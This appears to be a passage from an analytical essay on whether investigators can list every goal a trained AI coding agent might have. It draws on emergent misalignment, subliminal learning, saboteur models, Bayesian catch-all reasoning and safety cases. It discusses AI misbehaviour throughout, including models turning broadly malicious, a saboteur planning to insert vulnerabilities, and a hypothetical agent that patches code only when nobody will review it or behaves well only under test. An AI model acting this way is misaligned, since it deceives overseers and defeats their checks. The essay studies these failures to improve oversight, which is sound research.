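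*Finding emergent misalignment* describes the discovery from the perspective of one of the researchers who made it. The team wanted to know whether a model trained on insecure code could tell that it wrote such code. While trying out the model, the researcher asked how aligned it was with human values, and it rated itself much lower than the original model did. A colleague suggested asking for a napalm recipe, but the model refused to give one. When asked for three thoughts about humans and AIs, it eventually gave a clearly misaligned answer. General hostility wasn't among the outcomes the team expected.

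Emergent misalignment contradicts an assumption an investigator might well have made, that narrow training produces narrow changes. Under this assumption, training on code can give a model new aims about code, or about whatever earns a good score on code, but leaves the rest of its behaviour roughly as it was. Of the four goals on the company's list, all but the long-term one fit this assumption. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on examples of insecure code becomes malicious in general. General malice doesn't help the model reproduce those examples, so it looks like an aim with no link to selection, which the behavioural selection model would exclude. The persona account can explain the result afterwards, as training that brings out a malicious character from the pretraining text.

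Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a second-hand summary of research on how narrow training can cause broad misalignment, mentions a pre-registered survey of AI safety experts and presents the outcome as a failure of prediction. A survey is better evidence than researchers' memories of being surprised, because it records the predictions in advance. However, experts can predict wrongly even when the right answer is on their list. An expert who gives broad misalignment a 10% chance has it on the list, and a survey that asks whether it will happen puts it there for everyone. To learn whether the experts would have thought of it themselves, the survey would have to describe the training and ask what might change.

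### What later work made of it

Other researchers have also produced the effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial and sports advice, respectively. The training examples need not be harmful. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, describes fine-tuning models on unusual aesthetic tastes and on scatological ones. Of the coherent answers, 5.88% and 4.52% were misaligned, similar to the rates some earlier studies had found with openly malicious data. These results also cast doubt on the premise that training on harmless examples leaves a model with harmless aims, although the rates are low and another AI model scored the answers.

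Other studies make the effect look more fragile. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote the same training content in different formats. Content written as code produced on average 52.5% less misalignment than the same content written as advice or chat. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a handful of good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, then traced most of the apparent improvement to differences in response length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment shifts substantially when different judges score the same answers. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* argues that some reported cases are overfitting, as when a model trained on risky financial advice gives more of it in reply to "What is your wish?" An investigator could have predicted that reply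 from the training data.

Li and colleagues go further, claiming that the whole phenomenon is predictable. They measured how far the model's internal representation of each test prompt lay from its representation of the training data before the harmful training. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more malicious answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice over 12 combinations of model and data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that they could predict a model's alignment scores after fine-tuning from its internal activity beforehand.

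These are good results, but the researchers already knew what to measure. Their methods predict where malice will appear once someone has decided to score answers for malice. For line 1, the harder part was thinking of what to ask. A team working in 2024 could have computed the same distances and still had no reason to ask the model what it thought of humans.

### Traits passed on through numbers

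Another surprise came from Alex Cloud and colleagues in 2025, who called it *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
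3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

This casts doubt on the premise that investigators can find the candidate goals by reading the training data, since nobody reading those numbers would list cats as a candidate. The company's investigators might rely on the same premise if they read the agent's specifications and tests, saw nothing about long-term power and concluded that training couldn't have taught the agent to want it.

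Nief and colleagues later found that the effect depends on LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the model's weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The effect is weak if the addition is too small or too large, and it disappears when researchers train all the weights. It also depends on the wording around the question. In one test, a student model that had learned from a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the prompt opened with the same standard instructions as in training. Without those instructions, the figure was 12.9%, compared with 8.9% for the original model. But they also found the effect for several animals for which the original study had found none, because they tried larger additions. They couldn't check whether the same limits apply to OpenAI's models, where the effect was reliable, because OpenAI doesn't publish its fine-tuning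 procedure.

The transfer is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) mentions recent work where it also occurred between different models, if the questions covered a broad range of subjects. A developer who trains all the weights on text from an unrelated model probably faces little risk of this transfer. Investigators would need to know which method the developer used before relying on reading the data.

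Something similar may have happened in Treutlein and colleagues' game. To make their saboteurs, they instructed a model to sabotage Anthropic, deleted the instruction and the model's private reasoning, and trained on what was left. When they gave one of these saboteurs the opening words "The next time I'm deployed", it continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities. Treutlein and colleagues suggest subliminal learning as a possible cause, but the training data still contained acts of sabotage, so the model could also have learned the aim from those.

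Even when researchers know that a trait has passed to a student model, they may not know which trait it was. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that in studies with owl-loving teachers, the student might have acquired a preference for owls or merely the concept of an owl. A model that only thinks of owls more readily would name the same favourite animal as one that prefers them, but the two might behave differently if asked to choose between an owl and a hawk.

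### Graders with a fixed set of answers

A test can record an unexpected result only if one of its categories fits that result. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model, before post-training, that unsafe behaviour belongs only in a specially marked context. They then trained it on risky advice inside that context and tested it outside. Across six tests of broad misalignment, the average rate was 17%, compared with 41% for a model without the earlier training. In one test, they asked the model "What are your goals?" 300 times, and a grader labelled each answer as aligned, honestly misaligned, or benign and human-like.

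Suppose the company asked its agent this question, and the agent truthfully answered that it wants its work to look successful to whoever reviews it. None of the three labels fits. The answer isn't hostile, so a grader would probably choose "aligned" or "benign and human-like", and the company would be reassured. The shares of the three labels add up to 100% whatever the model says, so the company can't tell from them that a category is missing. The grader also sees only what the model says about itself, so "honestly misaligned" covers only a model that admits to a bad goal, and a model that lies about it will sound aligned.

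Three labels may be quite enough for O'Brien and colleagues' purpose, which was to compare differently trained versions of one model. But a low share for "honestly misaligned" does not eliminate every goal except good or harmless ones. Another of their six tests is more open, with separate labels for refusals, incoherent answers, satire and off-topic answers, so that these don't count as misaligned.

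A label for "some other goal" would help here, even though a catch-all is useless as a hypothesis, because the label only has to collect the answers that fit nowhere else. A person can then read them and perhaps find a goal to add to the list.

Tests in subliminal learning research could similarly miss changes they weren't designed to find. If the teacher's favourite colour is emerald, the natural test is whether the student now says "emerald". *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) recorded how training from each of 30 teachers with a favourite colour changed the student's preference for all 30 colours. Students often moved towards a related colour, which a test for the teacher's colour alone can miss. The list of colours is still closed, but it is longer, and the researchers check every entry instead of only the expected one.

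### Why the record gives no failure rate

A percentage worked out from the published surprises and successes would be unreliable, because researchers publish surprises. Thousands of fine-tuning runs may have gone as expected, but nobody writes a paper to announce that a model trained on tax law got better at tax law and otherwise stayed the same. Ruhmkorff's complaint about Stanford's historical examples applies here too, since the way we learn of cases guarantees that failures are over-represented.

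There is also a bias in the other direction, because when investigators miss a surprise, their list appears to have contained the truth. *Finding emergent misalignment* largely describes ways the discovery might not have happened. OpenAI's automatic check had rejected the training file, and the researcher cleaned it up and tried again. With 2,000 examples instead of 6,000, the effect would have been very weak. The question about humans and AIs, as published, gets a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time, so someone who asked it ten times would have a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The post concludes that other people may be very close to interesting things and still be missing them.

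So we don't know how many lists people have made or how many of those left out the true goal. The auditing games avoid both problems because their organisers know the answer and count every attempt, but the results cover only goals that people thought of planting.

### A study that would yield one

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) have already built much of what is needed for such a study. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sycophancy and deception, before and after. This gave them more than 5,000 questions of the form "will training this model on this data make it noticeably more deceptive?" A forecaster sees the data and a description of the model, then answers with a probability.

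Leading AI models did badly at this. Given one case in which a misbehaviour increased and one in which it didn't, they ranked the case with the increase higher between 48% and 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A forecaster that Chen and colleagues trained for the task reached 80%. Their tests are multiple-choice questions, which are only a rough guide to how a model behaves in open conversation, and all the training was supervised fine-tuning on small datasets. Still, Chen and colleagues count every case, including the uninteresting ones, and the forecasts don't depend on anyone's memory.

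The benchmark can't measure misbehaviours outside the 16. Chen and colleagues suggest withholding some of the 16 while training the forecaster, then checking whether it still flags the data that cause them. This would test whether the forecaster can detect misbehaviours it wasn't trained on, though the researchers would still be choosing from failures they know about.

To estimate how often investigators' lists fail, researchers could change the design as follows:

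- They choose the training runs before anyone knows the results, ideally by sampling runs that developers are doing anyway.
- Before each run, investigators write down their goal hypotheses, with predictions specific enough to be wrong.
- Afterwards, people who haven't seen the lists study the model as openly as they can and describe what it does.
- Judges decide, by a standard fixed in advance, whether any listed hypothesis predicted those descriptions.
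- The researchers publish every case.

If five lists out of five contained the answer, the failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Sixty out of sixty would lower that limit to about 5%, and 299 out of 299 would lower it to 1%. These limits assume that the cases are independent. AuditBench has 896 runs for each set of tools (56 models with 16 runs each), but they cover only 14 behaviours in versions of one original model, so they are much weaker evidence about a fifteenth behaviour than 896 independent cases would be.

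The study would also have to use systems like the one in question. A rate measured on small fine-tuned chat models might not hold for a coding agent after long reinforcement learning.

Even in a large study, investigators could not check their lists against a known answer, because nobody plants the goal in an ordinary training run. If the open-ended examination turns up behaviour that no listed hypothesis predicted, the list has failed. If it turns up none, the list may be complete, but the examiners may also have stopped too early. The measured failure rate would therefore be a minimum, provided the judging is sound.

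## How doubt about the list carries over to the conclusion

With a failure rate for lists like the company's, the investigators could estimate how likely their list was to be incomplete before they ran any trials. But they need that probability after the trials, when only learned proxies remain on the list. The trials change the probability, often raising it, because they rule out goals on the list without necessarily ruling out any of the unlisted goals in the catch-all.

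### Where the probability goes

Suppose the investigators start with the probabilities in the first column below. Each trial rules out one goal. The proxy hypothesis, that the agent pursues apparent success, predicts all three results with certainty, and we assume that any unlisted goal the agent might have would too. After each trial, the investigators drop the goal it ruled out and scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 100%.

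| | At the start | After the bad test | After the reward file | After the monitoring trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | 35% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward | 15% | 23.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term goal | 15% | 23.1% | 30% | 0% |
| Learned proxies | 30% | 46.2% | 60% | 85.7% |
| None of these | 5% | 7.7% | 10% | 14.3% |

Each trial makes the investigators more confident in the proxy hypothesis and more doubtful that their list contains the true goal. The probabilities of the proxies and the catch-all stay in a ratio of six to one, because the trials favour neither over the other.

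The general formula comes from Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence. Let *h* be the survivor's probability at the start and *e* the catch-all's. Let *c* be the probability that the evidence would have come out as it did if the true goal were not on the list. The theorem multiplies each starting probability by the probability that the hypothesis gave the evidence, then rescales. The survivor keeps *h* × 1, the catch-all keeps *e* × *c*, and the other goals keep nothing, so

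probability of the catch-all after the trials = *ec* / (*h* + *ec*).

With *h* = 0.30, *e* = 0.05 and *c* = 1, this gives the 14.3% in the table. If *c* is only 0.1, the doubt falls to 1.6%. It stays at 5% if *c* equals *h*/(1 − *e*), which is about 32% here. That is the probability of the evidence if the true goal is on the list, since proxies held 30 of the list's 95 points and every other listed goal predicted something else. So the doubt grows if the evidence was more probable under the unlisted goals than under the listed ones.

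Sherlock Holmes held that once you have eliminated the impossible, whatever remains, "however improbable, must be the truth". This works if *e* is exactly zero. Otherwise, an improbable survivor is a sign that the list may have left something out. Suppose the investigators had given proxies only 5% before the trials, the same as the catch-all. With *c* = 1, the trials would leave the two at 50% each.

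The investigators can also work backwards from the doubt they are willing to accept. To finish with at most 1% doubt when *c* = 1, they would have to start with *e* no higher than 0.3% if *h* is 0.30, or 0.05% if *h* is 0.05. They would need nearly 1,000 independent lists without a failure to show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate was even as low as 0.3%.

The existing evidence is much less reassuring. With the best tool in AuditBench, the investigator's ten guesses missed the planted behaviour in 42% of runs. If the company set *e* at 42% and scaled down the probabilities of its four goals in proportion, the catch-all would have a probability of 70% after the trials. AuditBench used a small model as its investigator, so 42% may be far too high for the company, but nobody has a better-founded figure.

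Norton credits the philosopher Ron Laymon with observing that Bayesian reasoning also puts inductive risk into assumptions, because it has to start from prior probabilities. Here, the risk in line 1 of the company's argument has become the number *e*, which people can dispute as they could the premise.

### How well does "none of these" predict anything?

*c* is even harder to estimate. According to Titelbaum (2024), a hypothesis may entail that a result will or won't occur, which gives the result a probability of 1 or 0, or it may give the result a definite chance in between. The catch-all does neither; its *c* is an average over all the unlisted goals, with each goal weighted by its share of the catch-all's probability.

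Suppose apparent success accounts for half of the company's 5%, and each of the three results has an independent probability of ½ under any other unlisted goal. Then *c* is ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅛, or about 0.56, and the final doubt is 8.6%. But the investigators could do this calculation only after thinking of apparent success, and the figure for the other goals is invented.

*The "catch-all" factor* (2015) reprints Barnard's remark that probabilities add up to one only if they take every possibility into account. But if nobody can say what the unlisted possibilities are, it is also unclear what the company's 5% starting probability for the catch-all measures.

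In *The Appraisal of Theories*, Salmon (1990) calls the question of how well the catch-all predicts any piece of evidence "utterly intractable", because answering it would mean predicting the future history of science. His example from astronomy shows why the question can't be ignored. Venus should always look like nearly the same crescent in Ptolemy's earth-centred system, but should go through a broad set of phases in Copernicus's. Galileo saw the broad set through his telescope, so someone who listed only those two systems would have concluded that Copernicus was right. But Tycho Brahe had proposed a third system, in which the sun circles a stationary earth and the other planets circle the sun. It predicts the same phases as Copernicus's, so a list without it would have omitted a hypothesis that made the evidence certain.

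Tycho's system also explained why astronomers saw no yearly shift in the stars' positions, which Copernicans could explain only by supposing that the stars were enormously far away. In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, Salmon judges Tycho's system clearly the best theory available until Newton's mechanics.

Salmon's solution is to stop asking how probable a theory is and ask only how it compares with a named rival. If we write Bayes's theorem for each of two theories and divide one equation by the other, the terms for the catch-all cancel:

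P(T₁|E) / P(T₂|E) = [P(T₁) / P(T₂)] × [P(E|T₁) / P(E|T₂)].

The left-hand side is the ratio of the two theories' probabilities after the evidence E, and the right-hand side contains only terms for those two theories. The formula also implies that evidence can't change the ratio between two theories that both entail it. The company's trials therefore can't favour proxies over apparent success, however many times the investigators repeat them.

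This is a sound way to choose which theory to work on. Salmon himself says that it gives only comparative evaluations, so the company can't use it to estimate how likely the agent is to pursue proxies. A company needs that estimate when deciding whether to release an agent, because a goal can be much more probable than each of its named rivals and still probably not be the agent's goal.

### Two views of an unknown quantity

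The philosopher Abner Shimony discussed the catch-all in a 1970 essay, and later writers describe his advice differently. According to Salmon, he thought science is so difficult and frustrating that we should give proposed hypotheses fairly low starting probabilities and the catch-all a fairly high one. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, report that he suggested giving the catch-all no number at all. These reports conflict if the numbers given to the listed hypotheses are ordinary probabilities, because the catch-all then gets whatever remains of the 100%. They are compatible if those numbers only compare the listed hypotheses with one another.

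In *Vindication*, a reply to a critic, Shimony defends his tempering condition, which says that a seriously proposed hypothesis should start with a high enough probability to have a chance of being accepted by the end of an investigation. The condition guards against Holmes's problem, because elimination can do little for a hypothesis that starts out far less probable than the catch-all. Shimony would judge whether a proposal is serious by asking whether it arose in circumstances that have produced good hypotheses before. People have centuries of such experience in physics but very little with lists of goals for trained systems, so the condition gives the company less reason to start with high figures for its four goals.

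Shimony also warns against letting unspecified doubts stop an inquiry. He argued that scepticism would "block the road to inquiry" if the suspicion that a sample might be biased in some way nobody can name could undermine every test. His argument can also be applied to a vague suspicion that a list is incomplete. It gives the investigators good reason to keep testing their list and to accept a surviving goal provisionally in the meantime, but less reason to release the agent, because they can correct a provisional belief more easily than the effects of a release.

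Ruhmkorff is more pessimistic about what elimination can achieve if Stanford is right about unconceived alternatives. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* points out that if no evidence counts against the catch-all, the survivor's probability can't rise above *h*/(*h* + *e*). It is hard to see how evidence could count against a theory nobody has stated. If there is probably an unconceived theory at least as plausible as the best one available, *e* should be at least about as large as *h*, and the survivor can never get much above 50%, even when elimination works perfectly on the listed theories.

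A complete list of very general options doesn't solve this problem. Ruhmkorff gives the example of human origins, where four options cover every case: humans evolved only in Africa, only elsewhere, in both, or not at all. As genetic data accumulated, scientists ended up comparing many theories about how much modern humans interbred with various older populations. The four options didn't help them choose among these theories, because they left out the details that the evidence was about. The broad reading of "proxies" has the same fault.

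### When somebody names a missing goal

The company's figures also depend on what its investigators do when a colleague later thinks of apparent success as a possible goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives a medical example. When doctors discover a new disease, they add it as a separate hypothesis about what causes a patient's symptoms and have to redefine the catch-all to exclude it.

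John Earman called one way of adding a hypothesis to the list "shaving off". The new hypothesis gets its starting probability from the catch-all, and the others keep theirs. If apparent success gets two of the catch-all's five percentage points, then after the three trials proxies are at 85.7%, as before, apparent success is at 5.7%, and the catch-all is at 8.6%.

But two points may be far too few. The catch-all held only five points, and the investigators chose that number before they knew what was in it. If they had thought of apparent success at the start, they might have given it 20% and scaled everything else down by a fifth. The same trials would then leave their confidence in proxies much lower, at 50%, with apparent success at 41.7% and the catch-all at 8.3%.

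Wenmackers and Romeijn report that Earman himself was dissatisfied with shaving off, partly because each later theory gets a smaller share than the one before. They propose a rule that keeps the old hypotheses' probabilities in the same ratios when a new hypothesis is added, without treating the catch-all as a single hypothesis with a definite prediction. This seems sensible, but the company can't use it to decide whether apparent success should get two points or twenty. Ruhmkorff adds that finding one missing theory is no reason to think there are no more, and may be a reason to raise the catch-all's probability.

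He doesn't conclude that scientists should always be agnostic. Evidence that they have missed nothing may arrive only after generations of failed searches for alternatives. He tentatively argues that, in the meantime, scientists may reasonably be more optimistic or more pessimistic about their best theories. Some will work harder on a theory they believe, and remaining agnostic about everything they use takes effort.

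These are reasons about what helps research, and they don't justify a company in choosing a low *e* because it prefers to be optimistic.

### Assuming the worst

The investigators could avoid estimating *c* by setting it to 1 and reporting the lowest probability the survivor could have, which is 85.7% in the main example. This works because the proxy hypothesis made the evidence certain, but most goal hypotheses predict only that some behaviour is likely.

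Let *s* be the probability that the survivor gave the evidence. Its lowest possible probability afterwards is

*hs* / (*hs* + *e*).

With *h* = 0.30, *e* = 0.05 and *s* = 0.2, the survivor's guaranteed minimum probability is 54.5%. If the investigators record more detail, such as which files the agent opened and in what order, *s* falls, because any one detailed record is improbable even under a correct hypothesis. If *s* is 0.01, the minimum is 5.7%. For a complete transcript it would be close to zero, even though the investigators would know more than before.

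It is a mistake to keep *c* at 1 as the record grows, because that assumes the unlisted goals predicted every file and keystroke, and hardly any real goal would. But Wenmackers and Romeijn define the catch-all as every way of assigning probabilities to the possible evidence other than those of the listed hypotheses, so it always includes a hypothesis that gives probability 1 to exactly what happened. A worst-case calculation puts all of the catch-all's probability on that hypothesis.

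Only the ratio of *c* to *s* affects the result. If the proxies and the unlisted goals both gave the detailed record a probability of 0.2, the survivor's probability would return to 85.7%. The investigators can therefore get a more useful minimum by deciding before each trial to score only a few outcomes on which the goals disagree, such as whether the agent edits the reward file. They should still keep the full record, because the unscored details may be the ones that no listed goal can explain.

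### Adding up the doubts

Real trials also leave some doubt about lines 2 to 4, since an agent that wants reward might have overlooked the reward file. The philosopher Ernest Adams proved that in a valid argument, the probability that the conclusion is false is never greater than the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false.

If a valid argument has a false conclusion, at least one of its premises must be false. So the chance that the conclusion is false is at most the sum of the chances that each premise is false.

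Suppose the investigators are 2% unsure of line 2 and 5% unsure of each of lines 3 and 4. With at most 14.3% for line 1, the total is at most 26.3%, so they can be at least 73.7% confident that the agent pursues learned proxies. All these figures have to reflect their doubts after the trials. If they used their original 5% for line 1, the total would be 17% and they would overstate how confident they can be.

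The limit also shows a drawback of longer lists. If the investigators expanded theirs to 30 goals and were 1% unsure about ruling out each of the 29 rivals, those doubts alone could add up to 29%. The total might be lower, since one faulty trial could cause several of the doubts. Still, a longer list improves the conclusion only if it removes more doubt from line 1 than it adds to the later lines.

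Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg consider what such doubts mean for very small risks in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). When an argument concludes that a disaster is extremely unlikely, they advise including the chance that the argument itself is flawed:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(argument flawed).

Suppose the company calculates that an agent with one of its four listed goals, having passed these trials, has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing serious harm. There is a 14.3% chance that the list is incomplete, and the company guesses that an agent with an unlisted goal would cause such harm 1% of the time. The total risk is then about 1 in 700, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the agent has an unlisted goal. A more careful calculation that lowered the first figure to 1 in a billion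 would barely change the total.

The 1% raises the same difficulty as *c*, because the company has to say how agents with unnamed goals would behave. If it assumed the worst here too, the risk could be as high as 14.3%. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg recommend seeking several independent arguments, so that one flaw doesn't undermine the whole conclusion. For instance, a company could limit its agent's permissions and argue from those limits without using the list.

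### Growing surer of a false hypothesis

All these calculations give the catch-all some probability at the start. If the investigators leave it out, they can't tell from their figures that a hypothesis is missing, and more evidence can make them increasingly confident in a false one.

Wenmackers and Romeijn describe a food inspector who wants to know whether a restaurant takes the required precautions against *Salmonella*. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection with precautions and a 20% chance without them. All five dishes she tests are positive. The probability of this is 0.01⁵ (one in ten billion) with precautions and 0.2⁵ (0.032%) without them. If she compares only these two hypotheses, the evidence favours "no precautions" by 3.2 million to one.

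But five positives in a row would be very surprising in either kind of kitchen, so she considers a third hypothesis, that her test strips are contaminated and always read positive. If she had given this hypothesis a probability of 1% at the start and divided the rest equally between the other two, its probability would now be 98.4%. She could find a sign of this problem only by checking how probable the results were under the better of the two original hypotheses, not by comparing those two with each other.

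The same thing can happen more gradually to the coding agent's investigators. Suppose they accept that the agent pursues learned proxies and want to know which bundle of them it pursues. Bundle A gives a lot of weight to keeping changes short, so the agent would use a quick patch instead of a proper repair on half of its jobs. Bundle B gives this little weight, so the agent would use a quick patch on one job in ten. The investigators treat the two bundles as equally likely and consider no other possibilities.

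The agent's actual goal is to make its work look successful. It patches whenever nobody will read the code, which is true of 35 of the 100 jobs they watch. Each patch multiplies the odds in favour of bundle A by 5, and each proper repair multiplies them by 5/9. After 100 jobs, the odds are about 74 million to one for bundle A, and after 200 jobs in the same proportions, that figure is squared. Yet bundle A gives the wrong reason for the patches, and it can't be used to predict which jobs the agent will patch.

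Robert Berk proved a general result of this kind in 1966. It covers the case where the true hypothesis isn't on the list, which learning theory excludes when it assumes realizability. Under fairly mild conditions, as observations accumulate, the probability concentrates on the listed hypotheses closest to the true one, meaning those that give the observations the highest average log probability. If one listed hypothesis is closer than all the others, its probability approaches 100%, however far it is from the truth.

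### Which predictions can expose the mistake

Statisticians guard against this by checking whether the data match the favoured hypothesis's predictions. Bundle A predicts about 50 quick patches in 100 jobs, and its chance of giving 35 or fewer is only 0.18%. That fit is poor even though the odds favour bundle A over bundle B by 74 million to one.

Investigators can't tell from a poor fit what is missing from the list. Salmon describes how David Brewster discovered that some gases absorb very precise colours of light but let through nearly identical ones. In 1831 neither the wave theory nor the particle theory could explain the resulting dark lines. Salmon says that, with hindsight, the catch-all was "looking very strong at this point". But the explanation depended on the structure of atoms, and the lines remained a puzzle for both theories.

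The overall count could also have matched bundle A's prediction by accident. If nobody was going to read the code on 50 of the 100 jobs, the agent would have patched 50 times. To detect the coincidence, the investigators would have had to divide the jobs by whether anyone was going to read the code. Bundle A predicts patches on about half the jobs in each group, but the agent would have patched every job where nobody was going to read the code and none of the others.

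The most useful predictions therefore concern circumstances that would not matter under any of the listed goals, such as who will see the work, how long the job has lasted or whether another agent is involved. The investigators should state these predictions in advance and test them on new jobs. If they split an old record in enough ways, they will probably find a difference that looks striking by chance.

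A fresh prediction also has to be one that would probably fail if the true goal were unlisted. Nearly any agent will pass a correct test when passing is easy, so *c* is close to 1 and the doubt about the list hardly changes. A job where the manager reads only the summary is more informative. If the agent handles it as clumsily as the proxy hypothesis predicts, the investigators can rule out apparent success as the goal. If that goal held two of the catch-all's five points, their doubt falls from 14.3% to 9.1%.

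To reduce the doubt below 9.1%, the investigators need results that the remaining unlisted goals would also be unlikely to produce. If three further trials each independently ruled out half of those goals, an eighth would remain and the doubt would fall to 1.2%. If all three ruled out the same half, the doubt would fall only to 4.8%. An agent that recognises tests and behaves as people expect during them could pass every trial, whatever its goal.

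### Recording the doubt in a safety case

Engineers who have to show that a system such as a railway signal is safe enough for a particular use often write a *safety case*, a structured argument supported by evidence. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, of the Software Engineering Institute, developed *eliminative argumentation*, a way of writing such arguments. Engineers who use it list reasons for doubting each part of the argument, called defeaters, and become more confident as they eliminate them. Any doubt they can't eliminate stays in the record as a *residual doubt*.

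A defeater for the company's argument might attack the conclusion ("unless the agent wants to look successful"), the evidence ("unless the agent never noticed the reward file") or the inference from the evidence to the conclusion ("unless the list is incomplete"). The first two suggest specific trials. The third can stay in the argument as a residual doubt, visible to anyone who relies on the argument.

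Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein report confidence as the number of doubts eliminated out of the number identified. This shows how many of the identified doubts remain, but the list of doubts can be incomplete, just as the list of goals can. Investigators may report three out of three because they searched thoroughly and eliminated every doubt they found, or because they stopped looking after three.

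Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tried out a related method on an imaginary company that wants to use an AI coding agent to write software for its robots, which work alongside people. Their draft safety case has a table of 18 defeaters, many of them still open. One is that the company may not have identified all residual risks, because using the agent may change how employees behave in ways nobody can foresee. They rate this doubt as high and say that more evidence or better arguments can't remove it.

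They also compared their draft with guidance on human employees who betray their employers, and found risks the draft had missed. For example, the agent might influence staff or help a malicious person reach the company's data. Borrowing another field's list is a practical way to make one's own more complete, but it adds only risks that somebody has already described.

During the trial, Barrett and colleagues changed the imaginary company's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in more controls and evidence for a later decision. They had not yet produced the record of residual doubt that their method calls for, because the safety case was too immature. They also did not derive their target of a 1 in 10,000 risk or estimate how confident anyone should be in it. The trial therefore shows more clearly how to expose doubts about a list than how to measure them.

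Barrett and colleagues separately applied the method to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares which claims that building superintelligent AI with current techniques would cause human extinction. One step in the argument assumes that nobody can inspect or list all the goals learned by a system trained with current techniques. Barrett and colleagues classify this as a *felicitous falsehood*, a simplification that isn't literally true but is true enough to improve understanding. Their reasons are that researchers haven't yet devised the necessary ways of reading a network's internal workings and that behavioural tests would be inadequate. They add that the claim probably needs more theoretical support before anyone can apply it to future systems with high confidence.

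For the company's coding agent, the simplification means refusing to set *e* to zero. This seems safe even if the agent's goals could in fact be listed, since the main consequence would be some unnecessary controls. The same simplification could do more harm in the book's argument, where it supports a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. If it were wrong there, countries might give up large benefits for a weaker reason than they thought. The simplification doesn't supply a value for *e* in either case, so it can't replace the calculation.

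Barrett and colleagues also ask the decision-maker to keep a register of what they don't understand. For each item, they record how well they understand it and whether the decision depends on it. If it does, they must close the gap, justify relying on someone who understands it better, or not decide. The company's register would need an entry for possible goals that nobody has listed. If the company plans to release the agent because a bundle of learned proxies seems harmless, its decision depends on that entry. The decision may not depend on it if the company's controls would contain the agent whatever its goal.
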